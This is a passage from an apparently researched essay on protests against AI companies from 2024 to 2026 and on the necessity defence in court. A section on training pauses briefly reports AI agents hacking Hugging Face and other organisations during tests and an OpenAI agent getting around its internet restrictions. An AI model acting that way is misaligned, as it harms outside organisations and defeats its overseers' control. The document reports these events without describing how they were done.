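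Researchers could not easily keep their fields secret, so they built fences. In 2009 the European Court of Justice ruled that governments could not withhold a trial's location from the public because disclosing it might cause disorder. In 2011 Thomas Bernauer and colleagues found that Swiss trials needed another 78 cents for security for every euro spent on research. The Swiss government later set up a permanently guarded site for experiments with modified crops, expected to cost €600,000 a year, so that scientists would no longer have to pay for their own guards.

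## Blockades and arrests at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Civil disobedience against AI companies began in October 2024, when a small group called Stop AI started blocking the doors of OpenAI in San Francisco. The protests are still much smaller than those of the anti-nuclear movement. In the best documented actions, police arrested between three and thirteen people at a time, compared with 1,414 in a day at Seabrook. The targets are mostly frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind.

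In August and September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after their own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' computers. The pauses resemble what protesters had demanded, but the protests probably had little to do with them.

### The groups and their rules

PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers know how to make them safe. It has member groups in 17 countries, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. PauseAI does not allow civil resistance or direct action, as Morgan reports in *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

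Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and wanted to use those methods. In 2022, Reichstadter had fasted for two weeks outside a Miami mayor's offices over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington over abortion rights. Kirchner was an electrical engineer. Reichstadter came to San Francisco in 2024, and they helped to found Stop AI.

Stop AI demands a permanent worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. Its members believe it would cause human extinction. They break the law openly and describe themselves as nonviolent. No company could meet their demand alone, and OpenAI could do its part only by giving up much of what it was founded to do.

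Stop the AI Race, led by the filmmaker and former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, asks for much less. It wants the head of every major laboratory to promise publicly to pause the development of frontier models if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. This condition addresses the companies' usual reason for continuing, that a rival would overtake any company that stopped alone. Mary Kaldor's disarmament movement opposed both sides' missiles for a similar reason. A company that made the promise would have to change almost nothing until all its rivals had made it too, but a refusal by any one major laboratory would leave the promise without effect. The group has so far held only lawful marches, although it describes them on its website as "just the start" (Financial Express, 2026).

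QuitGPT asks people to stop using ChatGPT. Such a boycott is legal and pressures a company through its customers, as the campaign against genetically modified food did.

In Britain, Pull The Plug began in January 2026 and has about 300 members. It favours direct action, which other AI campaigns have rejected. Formosa Deportiva describes how four members met in a London bar that autumn to plan to disrupt an industry dinner where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was speaking. One was a former climate protester and another knew the anti-nuclear movement. Two of them unfurled a banner and shouted until people wrestled them out of the door, while a third filmed it for Instagram. The group's main backer is an anonymous AI industry worker.

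### Locked doors and a 30-day fast

Between October 2024 and February 2025, Stop AI blocked entrances at OpenAI's San Francisco offices several times. According to *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025), three members chained themselves to the doors during one of the 2024 blockades to keep employees from going to work. Police arrested them, and they were still awaiting trial a year later. Like the open occupations of reactor sites, the blockade was both civil disobedience and direct action.

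OpenAI made no known concession, and nobody has shown that the blockades delayed a model. A blocked door may keep some people out of an office for a few hours, but the company trains its models in data centres elsewhere, and those kept running.

Reichstadter then tried a legal form of protest, a hunger strike. On 1 September 2025 he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard near an entrance to Anthropic's headquarters and stopped eating. He delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, to stop developing frontier AI, according to *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (Thubron, 2026). He lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Trazzi began his own fast outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters a few days after Reichstadter and ended it sooner.

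Reichstadter was asking Anthropic to give up its main business. Trazzi told Dazed that he had looked for something Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, "might actually do" within weeks, and he settled on the conditional pause. Trazzi later wrote that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed along his letter.

Business Insider, The Verge and other outlets covered the fasts, but neither AI company responded. In January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause, and he answered "I think so". Stop the AI Race cites this answer on its website, and it is the closest any target has come to meeting a protester's demand. It is weak evidence of influence, because the answer was brief, came four months after the fast and committed DeepMind to nothing, and Hassabis may have held the opinion all along.

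### Kirchner's disappearance and attacks by others

In November 2025 Kirchner told a friend that it was too late for nonviolence, then disappeared. His friends warned the police that OpenAI employees might be in danger, and OpenAI locked down its headquarters. He was still missing in July 2026, according to Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal article.

Stop AI broke with him. By 21 November it had an interim leader, Matthew Hall, who was still telling reporters that the group was nonviolent. Warning the police must have hurt the group by linking it to a threat against ordinary employees, but keeping quiet would have been much riskier, above all for those employees. Protesters' willingness to be arrested does little to reassure the public once people suspect that some of them may turn violent.

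Other opponents of AI have used violence. In April 2026 an unknown gunman fired 13 shots at a politician's house in Indianapolis and left a note that read "no data centers". The same month, police arrested a student over an attack on the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) also mentions two cases of property damage. Activists threw balloons filled with acid at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and vandals damaged Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

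None of this fits the definition of civil disobedience, and much of it had little to do with the fear of extinction that motivates Stop AI. The note in Indianapolis was about data centres, and so was some of the graffiti at Mila. But news reports can easily treat these events as connected. Omni presents Kirchner's disappearance and the two April attacks as parts of one story about activists becoming more radical. PauseAI's ban on law-breaking gives it a simple answer to such reports, while Stop AI has to explain that it will break some laws and not others.

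### The marches, and thirteen arrests in Washington

Stop the AI Race held its first large march in March 2026. Nearly 200 people walked from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Members of PauseAI and QuitGPT took part, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history.

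About 400 people came to the next march, on 11 July, which went past the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some had come because of rising rents, job losses or environmental harm, so the crowd's concerns were broader than the organisers' single demand. People with different concerns also shared a camp at Wyhl, where they worried about fog, radiation and democracy. Financial Express reported that the companies had not responded directly to the demand.

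The third march, on 17 September, drew only dozens of people. They walked from OpenAI to Anthropic, whose offices are next to the venue of a technology conference with some 43,000 visitors, and then to City Hall. They asked the mayor to declare a local AI state of emergency and called on employees of both companies to quit, as Africanews reports in *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*. Turnout was low even though alarming news about AI had filled the previous weeks, probably in part because 17 September was a Thursday and the July march had been on a Saturday. A month later, protesters rallied outside OpenAI again as part of a nationwide day of action for a freeze on rapid AI development and for new laws from Congress, which KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes.

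All these marches were legal. The largest number of arrests came on 10 August 2026, when students occupied OpenAI's office in Washington. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police removed and arrested 13 of them after two hours. OpenAI uses this office to lobby politicians, so the occupation could only draw attention to the company's political influence, not slow its research, even if it had lasted for weeks. There is no sign that OpenAI changed anything because of it.

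### The day Anthropic sold its shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after the largest initial public offering in history. The company raised about $81 billion and was worth about $2 trillion, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, a summary of a Guardian report.

More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters that day. Many wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The speakers included David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* reports that the crowd included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". This part of the protest was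 lawful.

Stop AI protesters then sat down in front of the doors. By 2:30 p.m., when most of the crowd had left, police had handcuffed four people, including Reichstadter (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). The police acted at the request of the building's owner and cited all four (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). New Hampshire eventually handled trespassers at Seabrook in much the same way.

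About 30 people protested at the Nasdaq building in New York on the same day, and police arrested at least four who tried to block the front door. These protesters had different complaints. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes organisers who feared that pension funds would buy overpriced AI shares and that teachers and firefighters would bear the losses. Others objected to the American military's use of Claude. Someone who wants safer pensions may not care about a ban on superintelligence, so Anthropic could not have satisfied both crowds with one concession.

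By the time protesters sat down at Anthropic's doors, the company almost certainly had its $81 billion, because investors in this kind of share offering normally agree to buy the new shares before trading starts. To affect the price, protesters would have had to reach investors in the preceding weeks, while they were deciding how much the company was worth. Even then, affecting it would have been difficult, because Anthropic had already told investors that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity", and they bought the shares anyway.

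### Callender's hunger strike

Four days later Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. He wants Anthropic to stop recursive self-improvement. He has published eight conditions and says he will end the fast if any is met.

Anthropic could by itself meet two of Callender's conditions for stopping. It could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or halt its AI research and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty between two countries to stop AI development. Governments could meet two more, by ratifying such a treaty or by using executive powers in California or Washington to halt recursive self-improvement in the United States. Callender would also stop if he found a better use of his time, if somebody produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than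 72 hours, or if his health fell below limits he has set.

The warning label is the easiest of these demands for Anthropic to meet, and its text would partly repeat what the company told its investors. But a company may find it easier to print such a warning in a prospectus, where it is legally expected to list risks, than on a product it wants people to use every day. Callender has said he will take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic agrees.

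Callender expects the fast to work through publicity. He told reporters it would be "bad press" for Anthropic if he had to go on for more than 40 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four days, and on Thanksgiving several others sat with him at a table with empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis (2026) asked for comment for *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*. On 2 December Callender was on his tenth day, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026).

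### The argument over stronger measures

Pho sees a gap between the urgent danger AI safety advocates describe and how little they are prepared to do about it. An advocate who expects human extinction within a decade but won't risk a fine for trespassing can look insincere, but may just think that trespassing would not help.

The movement's history also explains some of the caution. According to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* in Transformer, people worried about AI have mostly tried to influence it from inside, by doing safety research at the laboratories or advising governments. The research group Social Change Lab found that this advocacy was slow and cut off from the wider public. People who work this way depend on access to the companies and may lose it if the companies associate them with blockades.

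*The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* argues that movements normally escalate when warnings fail. Researchers raise the alarm, powerful interests ignore them, campaigners hold demonstrations, and when these fail too, some turn to sit-ins and blockades. The essay's example is Ende Gelände, a German anti-coal movement. This describes how movements behave quite accurately, and Stop AI's history fits it, but it doesn't show that sit-ins and blockades work better than the earlier steps. Protesters at Brokdorf, and at Seabrook after 1978, achieved less when they escalated.

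Those in the movement who oppose blockades worry that they will make AI engineers hostile to safety work, make the subject partisan and give the public a crude picture of the problem. They also point to what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 people who share a cause each consider chaining themselves to a laboratory's door, which would in fact harm the cause. If each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it a good idea, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 people it is over 99%. The critics conclude that people should hold back from an action if most of their allies think it harmful.

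The calculation assumes that the action is harmful, which is the point in dispute. If a blockade would help, the same rule lets a cautious majority prevent it. The Clamshell Alliance even let any single member block a proposal, and eventually it could hardly decide anything. People in a small movement also talk to each other before they act, so their mistakes are not independent. The true figure could therefore be well below 64%.

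Hunger strikes have divided people further. Some think that nobody should risk their life without a careful account of how the fast would change anything, and that the recent fasts lack one. A prison has to respond to a fasting prisoner because it has a duty to keep him alive, but Anthropic has no such duty towards a man fasting on the pavement, so he depends on public sympathy. Defenders reply that the civil rights movement also started small, with people who risked their health before they had much support.

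Luccioni and LaCroix object to the message more than to the tactics. They think talk of an all-powerful AI helps the companies by making their products seem more valuable and distracting from current harms. Anthropic's share sale is consistent with this, since investors paid a record sum for shares in a company that warned them of catastrophe. But they may have bought the shares because of its revenue, despite the warning. A few hundred marchers also probably add little to claims that the heads of the companies make themselves to far larger audiences.

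### Whether protest contributed to the training pauses

The pauses followed a series of security failures. Between 11 and 13 July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

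On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and within days the company paused further training and tool use for its most capable models.

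Judging by the dates alone, the protests could have played a part in the two companies' decisions. The 13 arrests in Washington came eight days before OpenAI's announcement, and 400 people had marched past its offices the month before. A company that had given in to protesters would also have reason to hide it, as Lothar Späth may have had at Wyhl. But no employee, leaked document or official statement has so far linked either decision to the protests.

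The companies' choice of what to pause also suggests that they were thinking about security. They stopped training and testing of the kinds in which agents had escaped or might escape, and OpenAI said that it would resume once it had better safeguards. Neither company gave up frontier development, which Stop AI and Reichstadter had demanded. The pauses also did not depend on what rivals did, which was the central condition of Trazzi's proposal. They did not last long. By early December OpenAI had a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model.

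Protest also had little room to make a pause more likely. If the break-ins alone gave OpenAI a 90% chance of pausing some training, protest could have raised that chance by at most 10 percentage points. The true chance is unknown, but a company whose agents have just attacked another business has strong reasons to stop and look for the fault, even without protests.

The influence of events on the protest movement is much easier to trace. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack. Formosa Deportiva reports that they reached 681 in the week of September when Coxon resigned and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The attack was a trigger event that brought in recruits, as the Three Mile Island accident had in 1979. One of the four people at the London dinner was a bartender who had never taken direct action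 before and joined because of that summer's news.

Protest may have had more influence on what company leaders say in public. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to coordinate the pace of AI development, which is close to what Stop the AI Race had been demanding since March. But he had warned about the dangers of AI for years, and Trazzi himself said that industry leaders had already asked the American government for regulation and been turned away. Because these leaders already agreed with part of the demand, their public statements are poor evidence that protesters persuaded them.

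Protesters might next claim a victory in California, where Governor Newsom is considering a special session of the state legislature on AI. Callender has also asked people to demand the session. Some of its supporters hope for a limit on the speed of automated AI research, though Newsom's plan mentions this only as a possible future step, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462*. These supporters have set up a website that helps people write in support of the plan, and Anthropic has cautiously endorsed the idea of a limit. If the legislature passes one, the governor's recommendations, this lawful lobbying and Anthropic's endorsement will be more obvious causes than a fast that began in late November.

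## The necessity defence in court, from Vermont Yankee to OpenAI

People arrested while protesting at a nuclear reactor or an AI company rarely deny what they did. Some use the necessity defence, which asks the court to acquit them on the grounds that they broke a minor law to prevent a much greater harm. Courts readily accept this defence from a hiker who breaks into a cabin during a blizzard, but seldom from protesters. In June 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who had helped to block OpenAI's doors, in what seems to be the first trial to test a necessity defence based on the dangers of AI.

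### What a defendant has to show

The rules vary from place to place, but American courts usually require four things. The harm must be imminent. The defendant must have had no lawful way to prevent it. She must have had good reason to expect that breaking the law would prevent it. And the harm she avoided must be greater than the harm she did. The hiker easily meets all four requirements. She will freeze tonight, there is nobody to ask, shelter will keep her alive, and a broken window is a smaller harm than her death.

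The judge usually decides first whether the jury may consider the defence. If the defendant's evidence could not satisfy every requirement, the judge can exclude the whole argument, including any expert witnesses. Many protesters have therefore lost on necessity before a jury heard the argument. In California, if the judge allows the defence, the defendant must then persuade the jury that her claim is more likely true than not, whereas normally the prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

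### Vermont Yankee

In October 1977 protesters blocked the main gate of Vermont Yankee, a nuclear power station in Vernon. The company had shut the reactor for refuelling and repairs, and the protesters wanted to stop workers from restarting it. The trial judge refused to let them argue necessity, and a jury convicted them of trespass.

The Vermont Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *State v. Warshow* (1979). The majority held that low-level radiation and nuclear waste did not create an imminent danger, because people who face a long-term hazard have time to respond without breaking the law. A meltdown would have been sudden enough, but the protesters had not claimed that one was about to happen. They had acted to prevent a possible accident, and the majority thought that danger too speculative.

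Justice Hill agreed with the result for a different reason. He thought legislators had already weighed the risks of nuclear power and chosen to allow it, and that a jury should not reopen their decision. New Hampshire's highest court had reasoned similarly in *State v. Dorsey* (1978), which concerned a protester arrested at Seabrook.

Justice Billings dissented, arguing that the jury should have heard the defendants' evidence and decided whether they were right. He noted that the evidence concerned this particular reactor, not just nuclear power in general. Experts were ready to testify that it was badly designed and operated and could melt down if it restarted, and the defendants said they had tried every other way to stop it. His argument has some force, since a court can hardly call a danger speculative after refusing to hear the people who would explain it. But opponents of any controversial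 technology can usually find an expert who expects a disaster, and the majority's rule keeps criminal courts from holding a new safety hearing after every arrest.

Vermont Yankee ran until 2014 without a meltdown. This does not show that the protesters were unreasonable in 1977, because a reactor with a 5% chance of melting down during its lifetime would probably not have melted down either.

### Direct and indirect disobedience

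A federal appeals court went further in *United States v. Schoon* (1991). About thirty people had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, and splashed fake blood around it to protest against American aid to the government of El Salvador. Three of them appealed against their convictions.

The court distinguished direct civil disobedience, in which people break the law they object to or physically stop it from causing a particular harm, from indirect civil disobedience, in which they break some other law. In the court's example, a city orders workers to put a suspected carcinogen into the drinking water, and someone who blocks the delivery is acting directly because she keeps the carcinogen out of the water if she succeeds. Putting blood on a tax office counter is indirect because it doesn't stop any money from reaching El Salvador.

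The court held that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience. Such a protest cannot end the harm unless somebody else, usually Congress, changes policy in response. And because Congress could do so at any time, protesters always have the lawful alternative of asking it to. The court also held that a lawful government policy does not count as a harm merely because people object to it.

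The claim about alternatives is the weak point. A right to petition Congress may be of very little use to someone whose petition has no chance, and a court that counted hopeless options as alternatives would require the hiker to go back into the blizzard to look for the cabin's owner. The point about cause and effect is harder to answer, since most protesters do need someone else to act.

Nearly all civil disobedience against technology is indirect as philosophers define the term, but the court's slightly different definition leaves more room for a protest to count as direct. The people at Vermont Yankee's gate were trying to prevent one reactor from restarting, which resembles blocking the delivery of the carcinogen. They would still have had to show that the danger was imminent.

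### An American acquittal

American juries have occasionally accepted the defence when a judge let them consider it. In 1987 a jury in Northampton, Massachusetts, acquitted 15 people who had protested against CIA recruitment at the state university. The defendants included the activist Abbie Hoffman and Amy Carter, daughter of the former president. The judge allowed them to call a former attorney general and former intelligence officials, who told the jury about the agency's illegal operations abroad.

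The evidence in that case concerned things the agency had already done, whereas opponents of a reactor or an AI system have to persuade a jury of the danger of an accident that has not happened. The acquittal also did not change the law or bind other courts, so anyone who repeated the protest could still be convicted.

### Lyng and "lawful excuse" in Britain

The Greenpeace volunteers who cut down modified maize at Lyng in 1999 could rely on an easier rule. Under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person has a "lawful excuse" for damaging property if she does it to protect other property. She must honestly believe that the other property needs immediate protection and that her method is reasonable, but these beliefs don't have to be correct or even sensible.

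The volunteers said that the maize was about to flower and that its pollen would contaminate nearby crops and gardens. In April 2000 a jury in Norwich acquitted them of theft but could not agree on criminal damage. A second jury acquitted them of that charge in September. British juries do not give reasons, so we cannot know whether the jurors accepted the legal argument or simply disliked genetically modified food.

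The same law had failed to protect opponents of nuclear weapons. In 1989 the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two women who had planned to cut the fence of an American base in Wales. They argued that the base would attract a Soviet nuclear attack that would destroy nearby homes, and that cutting the fence might persuade the Americans to leave. The court found the connection between a cut fence and a saved house too remote, and saw no immediate need for protection. At Lyng, by contrast, the plants were at most weeks from releasing pollen, and a plant sealed in a bag could not release any. The American court drew essentially the same distinction in 1991 with its example of the water supply.

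Greenpeace used the rule successfully again in 2008, after six activists climbed the chimney of a coal-fired power station at Kingsnorth in Kent and painted the prime minister's first name on it. James Hansen, a leading NASA climate scientist, told the jury that carbon emissions would damage property around the world, and the jury acquitted all six.

Senior judges have since narrowed such defences. In 2006 the House of Lords ruled against people who had broken into an airbase to hinder the invasion of Iraq, and Lord Hoffmann added that citizens of a working democracy must normally leave the use of force to the state. In 2022 the Court of Appeal held that the right to protest does not excuse significant damage to property. Another form of lawful excuse is a belief that the owner would have consented to the damage. In 2024 the court rejected defendants' argument that owners would have consented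 if they had understood climate change.

### Split verdicts in 2025

British climate protesters still won some cases. In November 2022 supporters of Just Stop Oil, a group opposed to new oil and gas projects, climbed gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway, and stopped traffic. In September 2025 a jury in Guildford acquitted three of them. Just Stop Oil reports that a jury at Southwark, in London, convicted six others later that year over the same week of protests.

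At Southwark, Judge Perrins ruled out necessity, "reasonable excuse" and the rights to free speech and assembly. He said it was "a court of law, not a court of morals". When the prosecution asked why the defendants hadn't tried a lawful route such as standing for election, one of them, Cosmo Cattell, said they had no time.

Just Stop Oil also complains that the prosecution refused to agree any facts about climate change, although prosecutors had agreed some in every earlier trial over the group's gantry protests. In Guildford, both sides had accepted that climate change threatens human existence. This may have helped the defendants, but agreement on the science does not guarantee an acquittal. In 2024 a jury convicted the group's co-founder Roger Hallam and four others of planning the gantry protests, although the judge acknowledged a general consensus that climate change is real and needs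 action.

In October 2025 a third jury cleared three people over orange powder sprayed at Stonehenge. Silk (2025), in *Three activists cleared over Stonehenge spray powder*, reports that they admitted taking part and relied on their rights to free speech and protest. The powder did no permanent damage, so the 2022 ruling on significant damage was less of an obstacle. Judges in Britain also cannot order a jury to convict, so jurors can acquit even when the judge has excluded every defence.

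### French acquittals and their reversal

French law excuses an act necessary to protect a person or property from a present or imminent danger, if the response is proportionate. In December 2005 a court in Orléans used this rule to acquit 49 volunteer reapers who had destroyed Monsanto's trial maize. The court accepted that the spread of modified genes endangered neighbouring crops. Another group won in Versailles a month later.

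Appeal courts overturned both acquittals. The Orléans court convicted the reapers in June 2006 because it saw no imminent danger that justified the destruction, and the Versailles court convicted the defendants in the other case the next year. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, also rejected the necessity defence for crop destroyers.

Acquittals were easier to overturn in France than in Britain because professional judges hear such cases there and publish their reasons, and the prosecutor may appeal. The reapers therefore had to persuade judges at every level. In the Lyng case, a jury acquitted the Greenpeace defendants without giving reasons, and British prosecutors cannot normally appeal against a jury's acquittal.

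Even so, the French activists sought trials and most British ones avoided them. Doherty and Hayes attribute this partly to the groups' different views of the state's right to judge them. The British night raiders had little to gain from a trial and risked punishment, whereas the reapers saw the courtroom as a natural place to correct their government. Hundreds could ask to be tried together, bring scientists as witnesses and speak to reporters outside. The publicity helped them even when the judges convicted.

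### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Stop AI planned to use its trials the way French activists had used theirs. According to a notice from Stop AI, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter expected to argue necessity in January 2025 over three blockades at OpenAI in September and October 2024. That trial did not take place as planned, and on 22 February 2025 they were back at the company's headquarters with Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about forty years.

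Reichstadter told the crowd they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, then locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. The protesters sat down in front of the door, and OpenAI called the police. Officers told them they were on private property and could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. The protesters refused, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. The police cited them and cut the chain.

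Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. The alleged riot was a sit-in, and the prosecutors' own account describes no violence. The three defendants readily admitted blocking the door and told reporters they wanted the trial to draw attention to their cause.

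They also hoped to question Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, which made national news. The court cancelled the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. The November hearing ended with a new trial date of 5 December, Levy reported, but the court moved the trial to the end of January and later postponed it again.

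When the trial began in 2026, Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity but did not yet have the judge's permission. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has warned for years about advanced AI, testified for the defence. In June the jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts.

The jury probably considered necessity as a formal defence. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* says that Kaufmyn made the argument and that the jury rejected it. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*, which summarises a Guardian report, quotes the same account from David Krueger, the AI professor who later spoke at the protest over Anthropic's share sale. Neither article describes the judge's instructions. If the judge put the defence to the jury, Kaufmyn got further than the protesters at Vermont Yankee, whose expert witnesses never testified.

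At a press conference described in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Mishaan said that the judge, Michael Begert, had since dismissed the count of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues". Such a ruling is plausible, because the California law on interfering with a business exempts constitutionally protected activity, which includes free speech. But the account rests on her lawyer's word, and news reports in August still listed the count among the convictions.

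Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven because each day in custody counted as two. The maximum was a year, and she had expected about 30 days. She also had to pay fines and fees, or work them off with 128 hours of community service, and stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order, but Gazetteer SF mentions no appeal against the conviction. Kaufmyn began her sentence on 14 August. She had already spent short periods in jail over nuclear weapons and other causes.

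### The defence applied to a locked door

The size of the harm was the easiest part of Kaufmyn's case. If AI may kill everyone, preventing that outweighs any inconvenience to OpenAI, and Russell was well qualified to tell a jury that the danger was serious. His press comments on the case concerned the need for strict safety guarantees. Such testimony helps to show that Kaufmyn's fear was reasonable, but not that sitting in front of a door would make anyone safer, so a jury could accept all of it and still convict her.

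Imminence was harder to prove. In November 2025 Kaufmyn told reporters that she believed there was a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years". A court that followed *Warshow* would say that a year leaves time for lawful action.

Reichstadter answered this by comparing AI development to being pushed towards a cliff whose edge nobody can see, so that the last chance to stop may come long before the fall. The argument is reasonable in principle. A passenger who knows a ship will sink on Thursday may have to act on Monday, before it leaves port. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal laws, requires only a belief that the act is necessary to avoid a harm, not that the harm be imminent. But the defendants would still have needed some reason to think 22 February 2025 was the last chance, or close to it. Stop AI had blocked OpenAI on several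 earlier dates and kept protesting afterwards.

Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* reports that Kaufmyn also spoke from jail of harms she said AI was already causing, including surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. A harm that has already begun is certainly imminent, but a defendant who cites one has to explain how a chain on one office would prevent it.

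Lawful alternatives existed too, although none of them looked promising. Stop AI could lobby, march or sue. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that in November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company to freeze frontier development. They sued almost 21 months after the blockade, so the case does not show that Kaufmyn could have won a similar one, or even found a lawyer to bring it. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt whether anyone can sue over such a disaster before it happens. But under *Schoon* a lawful option counts even if it will probably fail. After her sentencing Kaufmyn said that Stop AI would turn to San Francisco's legislators because they were the ones who needed to stop the companies. A prosecutor could have asked why the group had not concentrated on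 them from the start.

The defence was weakest on the link between the act and the harm. OpenAI trains its models in data centres elsewhere, and on a Saturday there was hardly anyone for the blockade to keep out. In the terms used in *Schoon*, this was indirect civil disobedience, because it could reduce the danger only by persuading someone else to act. *Schoon* binds federal courts in the western states, not a California court trying a state offence, but its reasoning applies equally well. The defendants' stated aim of raising awareness weakened the defence further, because the police had offered them a lawful place to do that a few feet away. Even if they wanted to stop OpenAI's work, blockading a nearly empty office was not a reasonable way to do it.

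By requiring a reasonable expectation that the act will work, courts avoid having to decide cases on guesses about tiny probabilities. Without that requirement, a defendant could argue that even a very small effect is enough when everybody's life is at stake. If the blockade lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average, since about eight billion people are alive, and eight lives are worth far more than a chain. But nobody can tell whether the true figure is one in a billion or zero, or whether the blockade slightly raised the risk by making the cause look foolish. The same calculation could also excuse much worse crimes, including violence against AI researchers.

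Nuclear protesters' necessity defence failed partly because legislators had already chosen to accept nuclear power. That objection is weaker against AI protesters. Justice Hill could point to lawmakers who had approved nuclear power and a federal agency that licensed each reactor, but no American law required a licence to train a frontier model when Kaufmyn sat down at OpenAI's door. Prosecutors can still argue that leaving an industry alone is a political choice, though it is harder to show that legislators weighed the risk of extinction and accepted it.

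Future defendants may also have better evidence of danger. Kaufmyn's jury reached its verdict about a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A jury that knew of the attack might find the fear of uncontrolled AI more reasonable. But to meet the cause-and-effect requirement, protesters would probably have to obstruct a specific dangerous activity, such as a training run about to start, and show that stopping it for a few hours would matter.

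### Publicity and the other defendants

The trial attracted less attention than Stop AI had hoped. About 20 members came to a press conference on the day it began, and Gazetteer SF was the only outlet to attend after being invited by email. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice, as she had learned the date only the previous Thursday. Her jail term drew much more attention. The Guardian covered it, and Democracy Now! broadcast her voice from the county jail. Russell said that she had "stood up for her beliefs", and Krueger suggested that she might become the Rosa Parks of AI risk, although Kaufmyn played down the comparison because her sentence was so short. The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety to achieve their aims.

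Kaufmyn's two co-defendants did not stand trial with her. Kirchner failed to appear at the hearing on 21 November 2025, around the time he disappeared, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI on 4 December for allegedly violating a court order to stay away, and the next day he was being held without bail. He was free by the start of Kaufmyn's trial and spoke outside City Hall that morning. Gazetteer SF calls Kaufmyn the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco, so no jury there had judged Reichstadter when police arrested him again at Anthropic's doors in November 2026.

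## What studies say about disruptive protest

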